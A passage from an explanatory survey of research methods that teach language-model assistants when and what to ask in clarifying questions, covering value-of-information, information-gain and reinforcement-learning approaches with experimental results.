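| GPT-4o picks from the candidate questions itself | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM without removing contradicted candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

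BED-LLM beat plain prompting with all six models in all three categories, by 16 to 72 percentage points. GPT-4o did much worse when it judged the questions without a calculation (fourth row), which suggests that the calculation itself matters.

20 Questions suits information gain unusually well, though. All wrong guesses are equally bad, so nearly anything that narrows the field is useful. In a second test, closer to an assistant's job, the system asked five questions about a simulated user's taste in films and then recommended ten films. The 200 user profiles came from real people's film ratings, and the simulated user scored the recommendations. BED-LLM again did best, but its lead over plain prompting was much smaller. The version without the second term was no better than plain prompting.

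### Stopping without a threshold

Information gain still doesn't measure whether a question is worth the user's time. Many systems handle this with a threshold, asking until the model is, say, 90% confident. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the decision-analytic formula instead. Its assistant has a fixed list of possible intents and states a probability for each. For each possible answer to a closed question, the assistant restates the probabilities and works out how much better its best action would then be. It asks the best question if the improvement exceeds a fixed burden of asking, and otherwise it acts.

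They combined two guessing games to test whether the assistant would respond to the stakes. Correctly identifying one of 100 animals was worth 1, and correctly diagnosing one of 15 diseases was worth 10. In one diagnosis, an assistant with a 90% confidence threshold stopped after nine questions and wrongly chose irritable bowel syndrome, while the value-of-information assistant continued to question 13 and correctly chose constipation. In one animal game, the value-of-information assistant stopped after eight questions, when it was 55% confident, and correctly guessed an alpaca. The threshold assistant asked 17 questions to reach the same answer.

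By the paper's count, the method matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions across these games, a flight-choice task and an online shop. With GPT-4.1 and a burden of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14 over what works out to ten animal games and one diagnosis, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold. A rule that used every question allowed scored slightly higher, at 14.40, which makes sense when each question adds so little burden.

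The largest losses came when questions were expensive. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a burden of 0.10, the method scored 1.38 and the best rival 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. An assistant with accurate probabilities shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the burden. So Gemini was probably overestimating what the answers would be worth. GPT-4.1 had a different problem. When the burden rose fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.05, it cut its questions per animal game only from 11.8 to 11.5. (The paper also gives two sets of Gemini scores that don't quite agree, so the exact margins deserve little weight.)

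### Acting, asking and free text

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, combined free-text intents with the value of information. They treat the conversation as an assistance game, and their system, REVOIR, looks one question ahead. When a user asks an ambiguous factual question, it goes through four steps on each turn:

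1. The model writes up to five possible intents and rates each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The ratings, scaled to add up to 1, serve as the belief.
2. The model drafts an answer and rates it against each intent. The weighted average, minus the burden of reading the answer, is the value of acting.
3. The model writes five questions. For each one, it plays a user with each intent in turn and writes that user's reply. It then updates the belief, drafts a new answer and rates that. The weighted average, minus the burden of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
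4. If the best question is worth more than acting, REVOIR asks it. Otherwise it answers.

With five intents and five questions, it imagines 25 replies before it says anything to the user.

The largest gains came in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant prepares breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. REVOIR, which asks all its questions before it starts to cook, satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose profiles were among the examples in its prompt and 56% for new users. Reflection-DPO, which was fine-tuned to ask questions in this kitchen, satisfied 44% and 43% respectively and asked about five times as many questions. All the methods in the table used Llama-3.1-70B, and the table's figures are for new users.

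| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Plain prompting | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples, belief over whole profiles | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, no examples, separate belief for each preference | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, example profiles, separate belief for each preference | 56.0% | 2.0 |
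| Knows the preferences from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

The result is impressive for a system with no extra training, but the value-of-information rule doesn't fully explain it. When REVOIR assigned probabilities to a few complete profiles and had no examples, it did no better than plain prompting. It improved greatly when it assigned a separate probability to each of 16 possible preferences. The prompt for that version also lists the kinds of preference to consider, such as cooking fat and portion size, and this may have helped as much as the calculations.

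Another comparison, on ambiguous factual questions, isolates the rule better. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that used information gain in place of value. With GPT-5.4-mini, that version and another that asked until its uncertainty was low enough came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The theory predicts this, since some uncertainty makes no difference to the answer.

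### When the user can correct a guess

All of this assumes that the conversation ends when the assistant acts. In a chat, the user can often object, which makes guessing cheaper.

Suppose again that the user who asks whether an outfit is appropriate is going to a wedding with probability 0.5, an interview with probability 0.3 or a barbecue with probability 0.2. Advice for the right event is worth 1, and advice for the wrong one is worth 0. Asking a question and getting an answer reduces the value by 0.1. If the assistant can't revise its first advice, guessing "wedding" is worth 0.5 and asking first is worth 0.9, so it should ask.

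Now suppose the user can reply, "It's a barbecue, actually," and get new advice, and that this correction also takes off 0.1. Guessing is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the assistant should guess. This is because the user has to correct a guess only half the time but always has to answer a question. If reading the wrong advice takes off another 0.2, guessing is worth only 0.85, and the assistant should ask. A correction also comes too late if the user has already gone to the barbecue in a suit.

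REVOIR makes this comparison by simulating the user's corrections as well as their answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on the factual questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. At a medium word limit, REVOIR asked 4.4 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When users could correct it, it asked 2.2 questions and received 1.3 corrections, for a total of about 3.5 clarifications. Allowing corrections raised the total from 6.9 to 8.1 for the information-gain version, and from 3.8 to 5.1 for an ordinary agent that reasons in writing before each move. REVOIR's total fell at every word limit except the smallest, where it rose slightly from 1.9 to 2.2.

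### Why not just let the model think?

A reasoning model might be able to weigh all this without explicit formulas. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini as an ordinary agent at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The models seem to use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether the question is clear. *ClarifyCodeBench* found much the same for programming tasks.

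Asking less isn't always a failure, though. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat every method that asked questions, including REVOIR, when it reasoned before answering directly. It did so by hedging between possible meanings of a question. For example, when asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The model that marked the answers didn't penalize the extra length, but a user would still have had to work out which actor they were looking for.

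### How good are the probabilities?

A model's beliefs are *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of those it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. Language models' raw beliefs can be far from calibrated. Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 guesses from a model after two questions about a famous person, and most fell on a handful of names, most often Vincent van Gogh. Some guesses contradicted earlier answers, as when GPT-4o-mini suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after being told that the person was male. Removing such candidates helped a great deal, as the fifth row of the 20 Questions table shows. But BED-LLM then treats all the remaining candidates as equally likely. This is reasonable in a guessing game, but for the hotel it would discard the fact that most guests can climb stairs.

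REVOIR's ratings have a different weakness. A possible intent is supposed to get 5 out of 10 if the user's answers reveal nothing about it, so it ends up with half the weight of an intent that the answers strongly confirm. The ratings for factual questions also measure how well an intent fits the answers, not how common it is among users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues preferred ratings to the model's internal probabilities because irrelevant details, such as typos and text length, often affect those probabilities.

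Dong and colleagues tested calibration by comparing the probability that GPT-4.1 and Gemini gave to their top choice with how often that choice was right. The models were reasonably calibrated about animals but less so about diagnoses, where the stakes were ten times higher. The test covers only the top choice, but a question is often valuable because of an unlikely intent. In the first hotel example, the probability that the guest needs step-free access is 0.2, and the answer about access is worth 1.4. A model that put the probability at 0.05 would value the answer at only 0.35. Since that is less than the burden of 1, the model would book the hotel that has steps instead of asking, even though it is right about what the guest most likely wants.

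Errors like this do less harm when the assistant is only choosing between questions, because the best question can still rank first even if all the estimates are off. In a sample game, Choudhury and colleagues found that the order of five candidate questions settled once the model had ten candidates for the target, well before the estimates settled. But to decide whether to ask at all, the assistant has to compare an estimate with the burden of asking, so the size of the estimate matters too. This may explain why Dong and colleagues' method did worst when the burden of asking was high.

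### The intent that isn't on the list

Good probabilities don't help if the user's true intent is missing from the model's list of possibilities. Suppose the model lists five kinds of hotel guest, and none of them needs step-free access. When it simulates asking about access, all five give the same answer, so the question appears worthless. The assistant will then confidently book a room without asking, even if the user needs step-free access.

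BED-LLM and REVOIR can add new intents after each answer, so they may recover if another question happens to reveal the missing fact. Handa and colleagues' OPEN can't learn about anything outside its ten features. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem in the guessing games by giving the assistant the full list of animals or diseases, so their results are harder to extend to a eulogy.

The kitchen experiments give a rough idea of how much omissions might matter. Example profiles from other people raised REVOIR's score for new users from 49.5% to 56.0%, probably in part because they showed the model the kinds of things people want at breakfast.

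Omissions from the list also distort the choice between open and closed questions. An imagined user can only mention what is already on the list, so none of these calculations includes the value of an unexpected answer to an open question. BED-LLM and the method of Dong and colleagues exclude open questions to keep the calculations manageable. But open questions worked best in the one test with live users.

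### What the user pays, and what the computer pays

All the systems that include the burden of a question use an assumed value for it. Dong and colleagues use the same number for every question and call this a first approximation. For factual questions, REVOIR calculates the burden from the number of words. The burden is 0 for messages up to a limit (100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user in the main tests) and then rises to 1 at twice that limit, so a short, blunt question about someone's health would count as no burden.

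In the kitchen, the penalty for each question was only 0.0005, yet REVOIR stopped asking after about two. An assistant given the preferences from the start still scored nearly ten points higher, so there was probably more to learn. REVOIR may have stopped too soon because it looks only one question ahead and can miss questions that are useful only in combination.

The users in the REVOIR tests were also simulated. Nine people read some of the logged conversations about factual questions. In 72 of 89 cases, they agreed with the simulated user about whether the last answer was satisfactory. In another test, the simulated user brushed off a fifth of the clarifying questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the most correct answers with both models tested when its first answer was final. This result is reassuring about vague replies, but real users who are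 tired of questions may leave.

The calculations also take time. With the open model Qwen2.5-72B, BED-LLM took about two and a half hours for the 100 animal games, compared with 26 minutes for plain prompting. On the factual questions with Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), depending on the word limit, while the ordinary agent used 2,600. REVOIR scored between 0.537 and 0.553 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.541 for the ordinary agent, so the extra computation improved accuracy little. At the smallest word limit, however, it halved the number of questions, from 3.8 to 1.9.

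Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that saving the user's attention is worth extra computation. That seems right for a hotel booking. But in a quick chat, the user has to wait while the assistant simulates 25 replies, and REVOIR's burden formula leaves out that wait.

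## How does a model learn to ask from the way conversations end?

Training can do much of REVOIR's work in advance, rather than while the user waits. The model practises in many conversations with a user simulator, and a program scores how each one ends. Training then makes the model's turns in a conversation more likely if it ended well and less likely if it ended badly. After training, the model just writes its next message, which will tend to be a question in situations where questions have led to good endings.

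A score for how a conversation ends reflects the better answer that a question made possible, which a score for a single reply does not. The methods differ in what they count as a good ending and in how they assign the score to earlier turns.

### Keeping the best of ten conversations

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) paired everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, with 110 invented people. GPT-4 wrote a short biography of each person. One describes Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes who sails to calm down. For each of 25,500 pairs, GPT-4 also wrote an ideal answer for that person.

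The model in training, Mistral 7B, saw only the request. A second model, Mixtral 8x7B, read the biography and played the person. Each round of training had four steps:

1. Mistral held ten conversations about each request with each simulated person, with up to three questions in each.
2. The original Mistral calculated how probable the ideal answer was after each conversation.
3. The program kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable and discarded the other nine.
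4. The original Mistral learned to imitate the questions in that conversation, along with the answer that the current version gave at the end.

The new version then started again at step 1 with different requests and people.

The score in step 2 is log p(g | t, s), where g is the ideal answer, t is the request and s is the conversation. Subtracting log p(g | t), which is the same for all ten conversations, gives the information gain, or how much the conversation revealed about the ideal answer.

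That information isn't always useful. GPT-4's interview advice for Zara mentions her sailing and mysterious letters she has been receiving. A question about her hobbies would make this text more probable, and so score well, even if the answer didn't help her get the job.

After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above the original model's on 72% of new tasks. GPT-4 had also written the ideal answers, so its ratings may have been biased towards answers in its own style. The win rate fell to 65% and 62% with two simulated users that the model hadn't trained with.

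Andukuri and colleagues tried two variants that failed. When they trained the model only on the questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal answers instead of its own, it learned to make up personal details, because the ideal answers contained facts that had never come up in the conversation.

### Counting satisfied users

Zhang and colleagues worked with factual search questions, which have short answers that a program can check. Several people had already answered each question, and where their answers differed, the researchers treated those people as users with different intents.

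The researchers scored a clarifying question by having a simulator reply to it once for each user and a model answer each reply. The question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. A direct answer's score was the share of users who wanted that answer, and a direct answer won any tie. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method that makes the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

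Their main experiment compares several ways of ranking the same candidate questions. The table shows F1 scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how much a system's answers overlap with the ones users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitates example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO, questions ranked by a reward model for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
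| DPO, questions ranked by how probable they make the right answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| DPO, questions ranked by the share of satisfied users | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one exchange ahead beat the single-reply ranking by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The method in the fourth row, which uses much the same score as STaR-GATE, did worse than checking the answers themselves, although only slightly with Llama 3.

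This test was easier than real life because the simulated users knew the right answer. Zhang and colleagues threw out any reply that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. With Llama 2, the best method also raised F1 from 25.4 to 38.3 on search questions that had only one right answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help even when a request is clear. It seems at least as likely that the simulated users gave hints that real users couldn't, since real users ask because they don't know the answer.

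The models in the last four rows always asked a question. Another version could choose whether to ask, and did so about 56–61% of the time. Its F1 was between 24.3 and 29.1, better than always answering but well below always asking. With Llama 2, the trained model's choices scored 24.3, while asking equally often but at random scored 23.4. So the training taught the model much more about what to ask than about when to ask.

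### Pairing a question with an answer

DPO can't teach a model to choose between asking and answering if both replies in a pair are answers. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper first released in 2024, therefore puts a clarifying question and an answer in every pair. The method is called Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT).

ACT starts from a collection of existing conversations. If the assistant asked a question at some point, that question is the better reply, and a language model writes a direct answer to serve as the worse one. If the assistant answered, the language model writes an unnecessary question instead. During training, the model also drafts its own reply at each point:

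- If the draft answers where it should have asked, or asks where it should have answered, it becomes the worse reply in the pair.
- If the draft makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange becomes the better reply if that answer is correct, and the worse one if it isn't.

One test used questions about financial tables. In one example, a user asked for a company's total liabilities, but the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model trained only by imitation gave the 2019 figure. The ACT model asked which year the user meant and, when told 2018, gave the right number.

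With only 50 training conversations, the model Chen and colleagues trained with ACT scored 82.2 for choosing correctly between asking and answering, compared with 69.0 for the model trained by imitation. For answers that followed one of the model's own questions, ACT scored 57.2 and imitation 43.5. With 250 conversations, these gaps shrank to 2.7 and 5.3 points. On a second test, which used questions about short stories, the ACT model gave better answers than the imitation model but wasn't consistently better at choosing when to ask.

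With 50 conversations, removing the simulation of the rest of the conversation from ACT barely changed the score for choosing between asking and answering (81.4 instead of 82.2), but lowered the score for answers after a question from 57.2 to 50.1. The simulated endings seem to have taught the model to use the user's reply, while the example conversations taught it when to ask. This follows from the design, which rejects a draft immediately if it asks where the example answers, or answers where the example asks. A question that the original assistant didn't think of asking is therefore rejected before its usefulness can be tested.

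### Averaging over possible endings

These 2024 methods use short exchanges, and most need a single correct or ideal answer. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to longer work on documents, code and maths problems. It also scores every kind of reply, whether a question, a suggestion or a draft.

Let h be the conversation so far, m the assistant's next reply, f a possible continuation and g the user's goal. Wu and colleagues define the *multiturn-aware reward* of the reply as

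MR(m | h, g) = E[R(h, m, f | g)], averaged over the possible continuations f.

The reward for a whole conversation has three parts:

R = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity.

For documents, task success is the similarity between the finished document and a target article. For code, it is whether the code passes its tests, and for maths, whether the answer is right. The second part penalizes long conversations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The third part is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives for how engaging and responsive the assistant is.

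Playing every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so the program samples three continuations of each reply and stops each after at most two more turns. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, with instructions to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and mention personal preferences.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks how the user wants to split the text. If the replies are scored at this point on task success alone, both get zero, because the first contains the wrong code and the second contains none. If they are scored after two more turns, the reply that asks the question scores much higher.

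As an invented example, suppose conversations average 1,000 tokens after either reply and λ is 0.0005, the value for coding. If the question leads to working code in two of three continuations and scores 0.9 for interactivity, its reward is 0.67 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.07. If the guess leads to working code in one of three and scores 0.5 for interactivity, its reward is 0.33 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.33.

The interactivity score can favour a question even when the question is useless. If both replies led to working code equally often, the question would still score 0.4 higher before the penalty for length, and it would lose that lead only if it made the conversation at least 800 tokens longer. The paper's instructions for judging interactivity reserve the top score for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". CollabLLM therefore learns partly from how its conversations end and partly from a score that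 rewards asking questions.

Wu and colleagues trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares one of the best versions with the original model, and with the original model when it was instructed to be proactive and ask for clarification.

| Simulated test | Original | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to target document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
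| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity, code | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity, maths | 44 | 46 | 60 |
| Tokens per conversation, documents | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Tokens per conversation, code | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Tokens per conversation, maths | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

The paper's headline figures are average relative gains of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity over the instructed model. In absolute terms, CollabLLM solved 4 more maths problems and 2 more coding problems per 100. The larger gain in interactivity is less surprising, since training rewarded it directly.

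On documents, versions that learned only from the immediate reply did worse than those that looked ahead, even when their reward included the same three parts. The version trained on coding also asked for clarification more often on questions about short stories, a task outside its training. It asked on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

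### A trial with 201 writers

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. They rated the conversation after every three exchanges and the document at the end, both from 1 to 10.

Users rated CollabLLM's documents 8.5 on average. About 57% of them gave their document a 9 or 10, compared with 39% of those who had the original model. The paper reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction, which matches the percentage-point gap between these two shares. Participants spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the instructed one. One user of the instructed model complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A CollabLLM user similarly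 complained about having to repeat information.

This is good evidence that people can like an assistant that learned from simulated users, but the set-up favoured asking. Before the conversation, participants wrote answers to at least six planning questions about their topic. They were then told to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once, as someone with a page of notes normally would. So they arrived with answers ready and held them back until asked. They also had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the trial can't show whether people would have put up with the questions for that long by choice.

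### Reinforcement learning since late 2025

Three newer projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It samples a group of attempts at the same request and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, trained a small reasoning model to stop in the middle of its thinking and ask the user something. They call this Proactive Interactive Reasoning. A wrong final answer earns nothing, however good the questions were. A correct one earns a base score S, plus a bonus if the model asked anything:

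bonus = S × helpfulness × (N − n) / (N − 1),

where n is the number of questions, N is the maximum number of turns, and a judge model rates helpfulness from 0 to 1. On maths problems with a simulated user, the model reached 32.7% accuracy, compared with 22.9% for the best rival.

As a side effect of the bonus, a correct answer earns 2S after one very helpful question but only S without a question. On a clear request, only the judge's rating discourages a needless question. A bonus for helpfulness with no penalty for extra questions did make the model ask more, while a bonus for brevity alone cut its accuracy to 25.1%.

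*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for using the right format and for the quality of each question, which a judge model rates on criteria such as relevance and clarity. It doesn't score how the conversation ends, but in simulated booking tasks, such as reserving a hotel or a restaurant table, the success rate still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8. However, DPO reached 45.7% using pairs in which one conversation included clarification and succeeded and the other skipped it and failed, so most of the gain didn't depend on reinforcement learning.

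A research agent may work for half an hour before it delivers a report, so scoring every practice conversation by its ending is slow. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards each question for how close its meaning is to an item on the user's hidden list of wishes. The model loses points for repeating itself, asking about something irrelevant or packing several questions into one message. Luo and colleagues found that the resulting reports matched users' needs better than reports that relied on the clarification steps built into commercial research agents. The benefit was larger when a more capable agent wrote the report. But this reward doesn't distinguish wishes that would change the report from wishes the agent would have met anyway.

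All of this training depends on the simulated user. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains its simulated user on human conversations, then keeps it fixed while the assistant learns from it.

### A good ending doesn't prove that the question helped

Suppose the hotel assistant asks a guest about decor, and the guest replies, "Modern, please, and I use a wheelchair." The assistant books the hotel without steps, and the conversation ends well. If this were the best of ten conversations, STaR-GATE's rule would keep it and train the model to ask about decor.

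CollabLLM is less easily fooled, because it averages over several continuations and compares different replies at the same point. If guests mention their wheelchair equally often whatever the assistant says, the decor question gains no advantage on average. Wu and colleagues argue in an appendix that their reward therefore captures cause and effect, whereas methods that learn from finished conversations capture only correlation. They have a point. The program chooses the reply itself and then samples what follows, much as an experimenter assigns a treatment. (The appendix also invokes "front-door adjustment", a technique for estimating effects when a hidden factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. The formula it gives is just an average over simulated conversations, which is all that an experiment like this needs.)

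But the experiment measures the effect of a whole reply on a simulated user. One reply may contain a question, a suggestion and a shorter draft, while the other contains none of these. If conversations end better after the first reply, training makes all three more likely, even if only the draft helped.

Three continuations are also too few to score a single question reliably. Suppose a question raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. If the program samples three continuations with the question and three without it, those with the question will have more successes about 44% of the time, the same number 31% of the time and fewer 25% of the time. These errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

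Training can also improve a model's final responses without improving its questions. Andukuri and colleagues tested this by having the original Mistral write the final responses to the trained model's conversations. If better questions explained the 72% win rate, the original model should have benefited from them too. Its win rate reached only 57% with conversations from the second round of training and fell back to 50% with those from the third, so much of the gain depended on how the trained model used the user's answers. Andukuri and colleagues think the original model had never learned to use such conversations.

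Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same model to write the final answers, regardless of how they had trained the system that asked the questions. Differences between the systems therefore come from their questions, although the simulated users may still have given hints.

In the results for Proactive Interactive Reasoning, the benefit of asking the user varied by task. Chen, Jiang and colleagues also trained a version by self-play, without a simulated user to answer its questions. On maths, it scored 20.8%, while the version that could ask the user scored 32.7%, so the user's replies probably mattered a great deal. On document editing, the self-play version scored 41.05 and the other scored 41.36. Both were far ahead of CollabLLM's 28.0 on the same test, but almost none of that lead came from asking the user questions.

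## How should training give credit to a single question?

A conversation that ends well may contain one useful question, two pointless ones and a lucky guess. If training scores only the ending, the questions and the guess all get the same credit. In 2026 several groups tried to score each question separately. One checks questions against a list of missing points. Three others reward a question for what the answer reveals, and a fifth rewards it for how much better the conversation goes with it than without it.

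### One score for a whole conversation

Most of this work builds on GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same request. The *advantage* of a conversation measures how far its reward, R, lies above or below the group's average:

A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, set out the full objective. Slightly simplified, training raises the average, over all the tokens in the assistant's messages, of

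min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − β × drift.

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clip function limits ρ to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, so that one lucky conversation can't change the policy much in a single update. The drift term (the KL divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

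Suppose an assistant has to book one of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Four practice conversations receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the first conversation, the assistant asked which airline the user preferred and then when they had to arrive. Training makes both questions more likely, although the airline question was useless. In the third conversation, the assistant asked about the arrival time but then booked the wrong date, so training makes a good question less likely. If all four conversations had failed, every advantage would be 0 and the assistant would learn nothing.

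Often, every conversation in a group earns the same reward. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in 31% and 38% of groups on two benchmarks at the start of training with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. On τ²-Bench, which has long customer-service tasks, they found it in 76% of groups.

### A list of missing points

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) defines in advance what a good question should ask about. Its benchmark, AskBench, starts from exam questions with known answers. A language model removes details the answer depends on and lists them in a rubric. In one example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes a question about "a patient" with chest pain. The rubric lists his age, his medical history, the sudden onset and the details of his heart trace. In a second set, the model adds false claims instead,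 and the rubric lists the claims the assistant should correct.

A judge model scores every turn. While the assistant should still be gathering information, its message earns:

- 1.0 if it asks about every item on the rubric;
- 0.8 if it asks about some of them;
- −0.8 if it asks about none of them;
- −2.0 if it answers instead of asking.

On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1.0, a wrong one −1.0 and yet another question −2.0.

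Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on these rewards with GRPO. On questions with missing details, its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of conversations in which it resolved every item before answering rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. The share in which it asked another question after everything was clear also rose, from 0.3% to 3.0%.

Better questions probably explain only part of this gain. The same training also raised accuracy on medical exam questions with no missing information, from 65.3% to 93.6%, about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is surprisingly high for such a small model, and the training and test material may have overlapped.

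Covering the whole list also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues trained one version of the model on missing details and another on false claims, then tested both on false claims. The version trained on false claims corrected every claim in 89.4% of conversations, compared with 64.1% for the other. But it gave fewer correct answers (54.8% compared with 62.8%) and asked needless questions in 46.3% of conversations. As written, the reward formula gives 0.8 to a question about a rubric item even if the user has already dealt with that item, which may have encouraged some of the needless questions.

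The formula also gives every item the same weight. One rubric, for a child with a swollen abdomen, includes the child's diet, country of origin and exact gestational age at birth, though a doctor might not need all of them. Someone also has to know the missing points beforehand, which is easy when a program has deleted them from an exam question but much harder when a user asks for a eulogy.

### Rewarding what the answer reveals

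An information reward needs no such list. STaR-GATE scored whole conversations by how probable they made an ideal answer, and three newer methods apply a similar idea to each question. They choose a text T that should be easier to predict once the user has replied, and calculate

reward = log P(T | conversation with the reply) − log P(T | conversation without it).

The methods differ in their choice of T and in which model estimates the probabilities.

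| Method | The text T | Model that estimates P | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The June 2026 information-gain method | The user's full goal | The model in training | Qwen3-1.7B |
| InfoPO | The assistant's own next action | The model in training | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B |
| CIGAsk | The correct final answer | A frozen copy of the starting model | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B |

The first of these comes from Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They trained a small model to follow a customer-service agent's work and ask the customer a question when something seems to be missing. In one case, a shopper wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a particular gift card. If the model asks how she wants to pay, she gives the card number, and the average log-probability of the tokens in her goal rises from −3.26 to −2.62. The reward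 for the question is 0.65, which means a typical token became nearly twice as probable. If the model instead asks her to confirm that she still wants the sneakers, the average falls slightly and the reward is −0.05. The reward for asking nothing is 0, so training also discourages pointless questions.

After training, the model asked 1.3 questions per task instead of 4.2. Deng and colleagues paired it with five agents on τ-Bench, a test with simulated shoppers and airline passengers. The average success rate was 27.3%, compared with 23.6% without clarifying questions. Most of the gain came from only 50 airline tasks.

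An answer can reveal a lot about what the user wants and still barely improve an agent's success rate, as the results for Qwen3-8B show. Its success rate rose from 15.4% to 17.8% with the trained model's questions. When the user stated the whole goal at the start, the agent succeeded in only 18.0% of tasks. Although the agent still failed most tasks, the questions had recovered nearly all the benefit that the information could bring.

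InfoPO, by Kong and colleagues, doesn't need a written statement of what the user wants. It compares how probable the assistant's next action was, given the user's reply, with how probable the same action would have been if the reply had been "No information found." A reply that doesn't change this probability gets no credit. This measure can be misleading. If a user mentions that they like window seats, and the assistant's next message begins by repeating this, the reply has made that message far more probable, whether or not the preference affects the booking.

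InfoPO therefore combines the information reward with the result of the task:

total advantage = A(result) + β × gate × A(information).

The gate is 0.5 when all the conversations in a group end equally well or badly and shrinks towards 0 as their results spread out, so information counts most when the policy can't learn from the results. Across 13 scores from three benchmarks, InfoPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 0.267 to 0.455 and Qwen3-4B's from 0.326 to 0.481. The best alternative training methods reached 0.410 and 0.416, respectively.

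Kong and colleagues also prove that an assistant can't succeed without information. To identify one of M equally likely intents with an error rate of at most δ, it needs at least

log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1),

where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. For 100 intents and a 10% error rate, this comes to about 5.5 bits. (The proof compares the user's reply with an average over all possible replies, while the training compares it with a placeholder, so the match is loose.) The theorem sets a minimum. It doesn't say that more information makes success more likely.

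CIGAsk, from Li, Wu and Meng, comes closest to the result itself, because T is the correct answer. It adds a bonus based on human labels of which questions are ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for answering it without asking, or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear question directly earns no bonus. The model also receives a separate reward for the accuracy of its final answer. GPT-4o played the user and was told never to include numbers, which made it less likely to give away the answers to the financial questions in the main test.

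Li and colleagues removed the information reward and the bonus in turn. The table gives their results for the 7B model on questions about financial tables.

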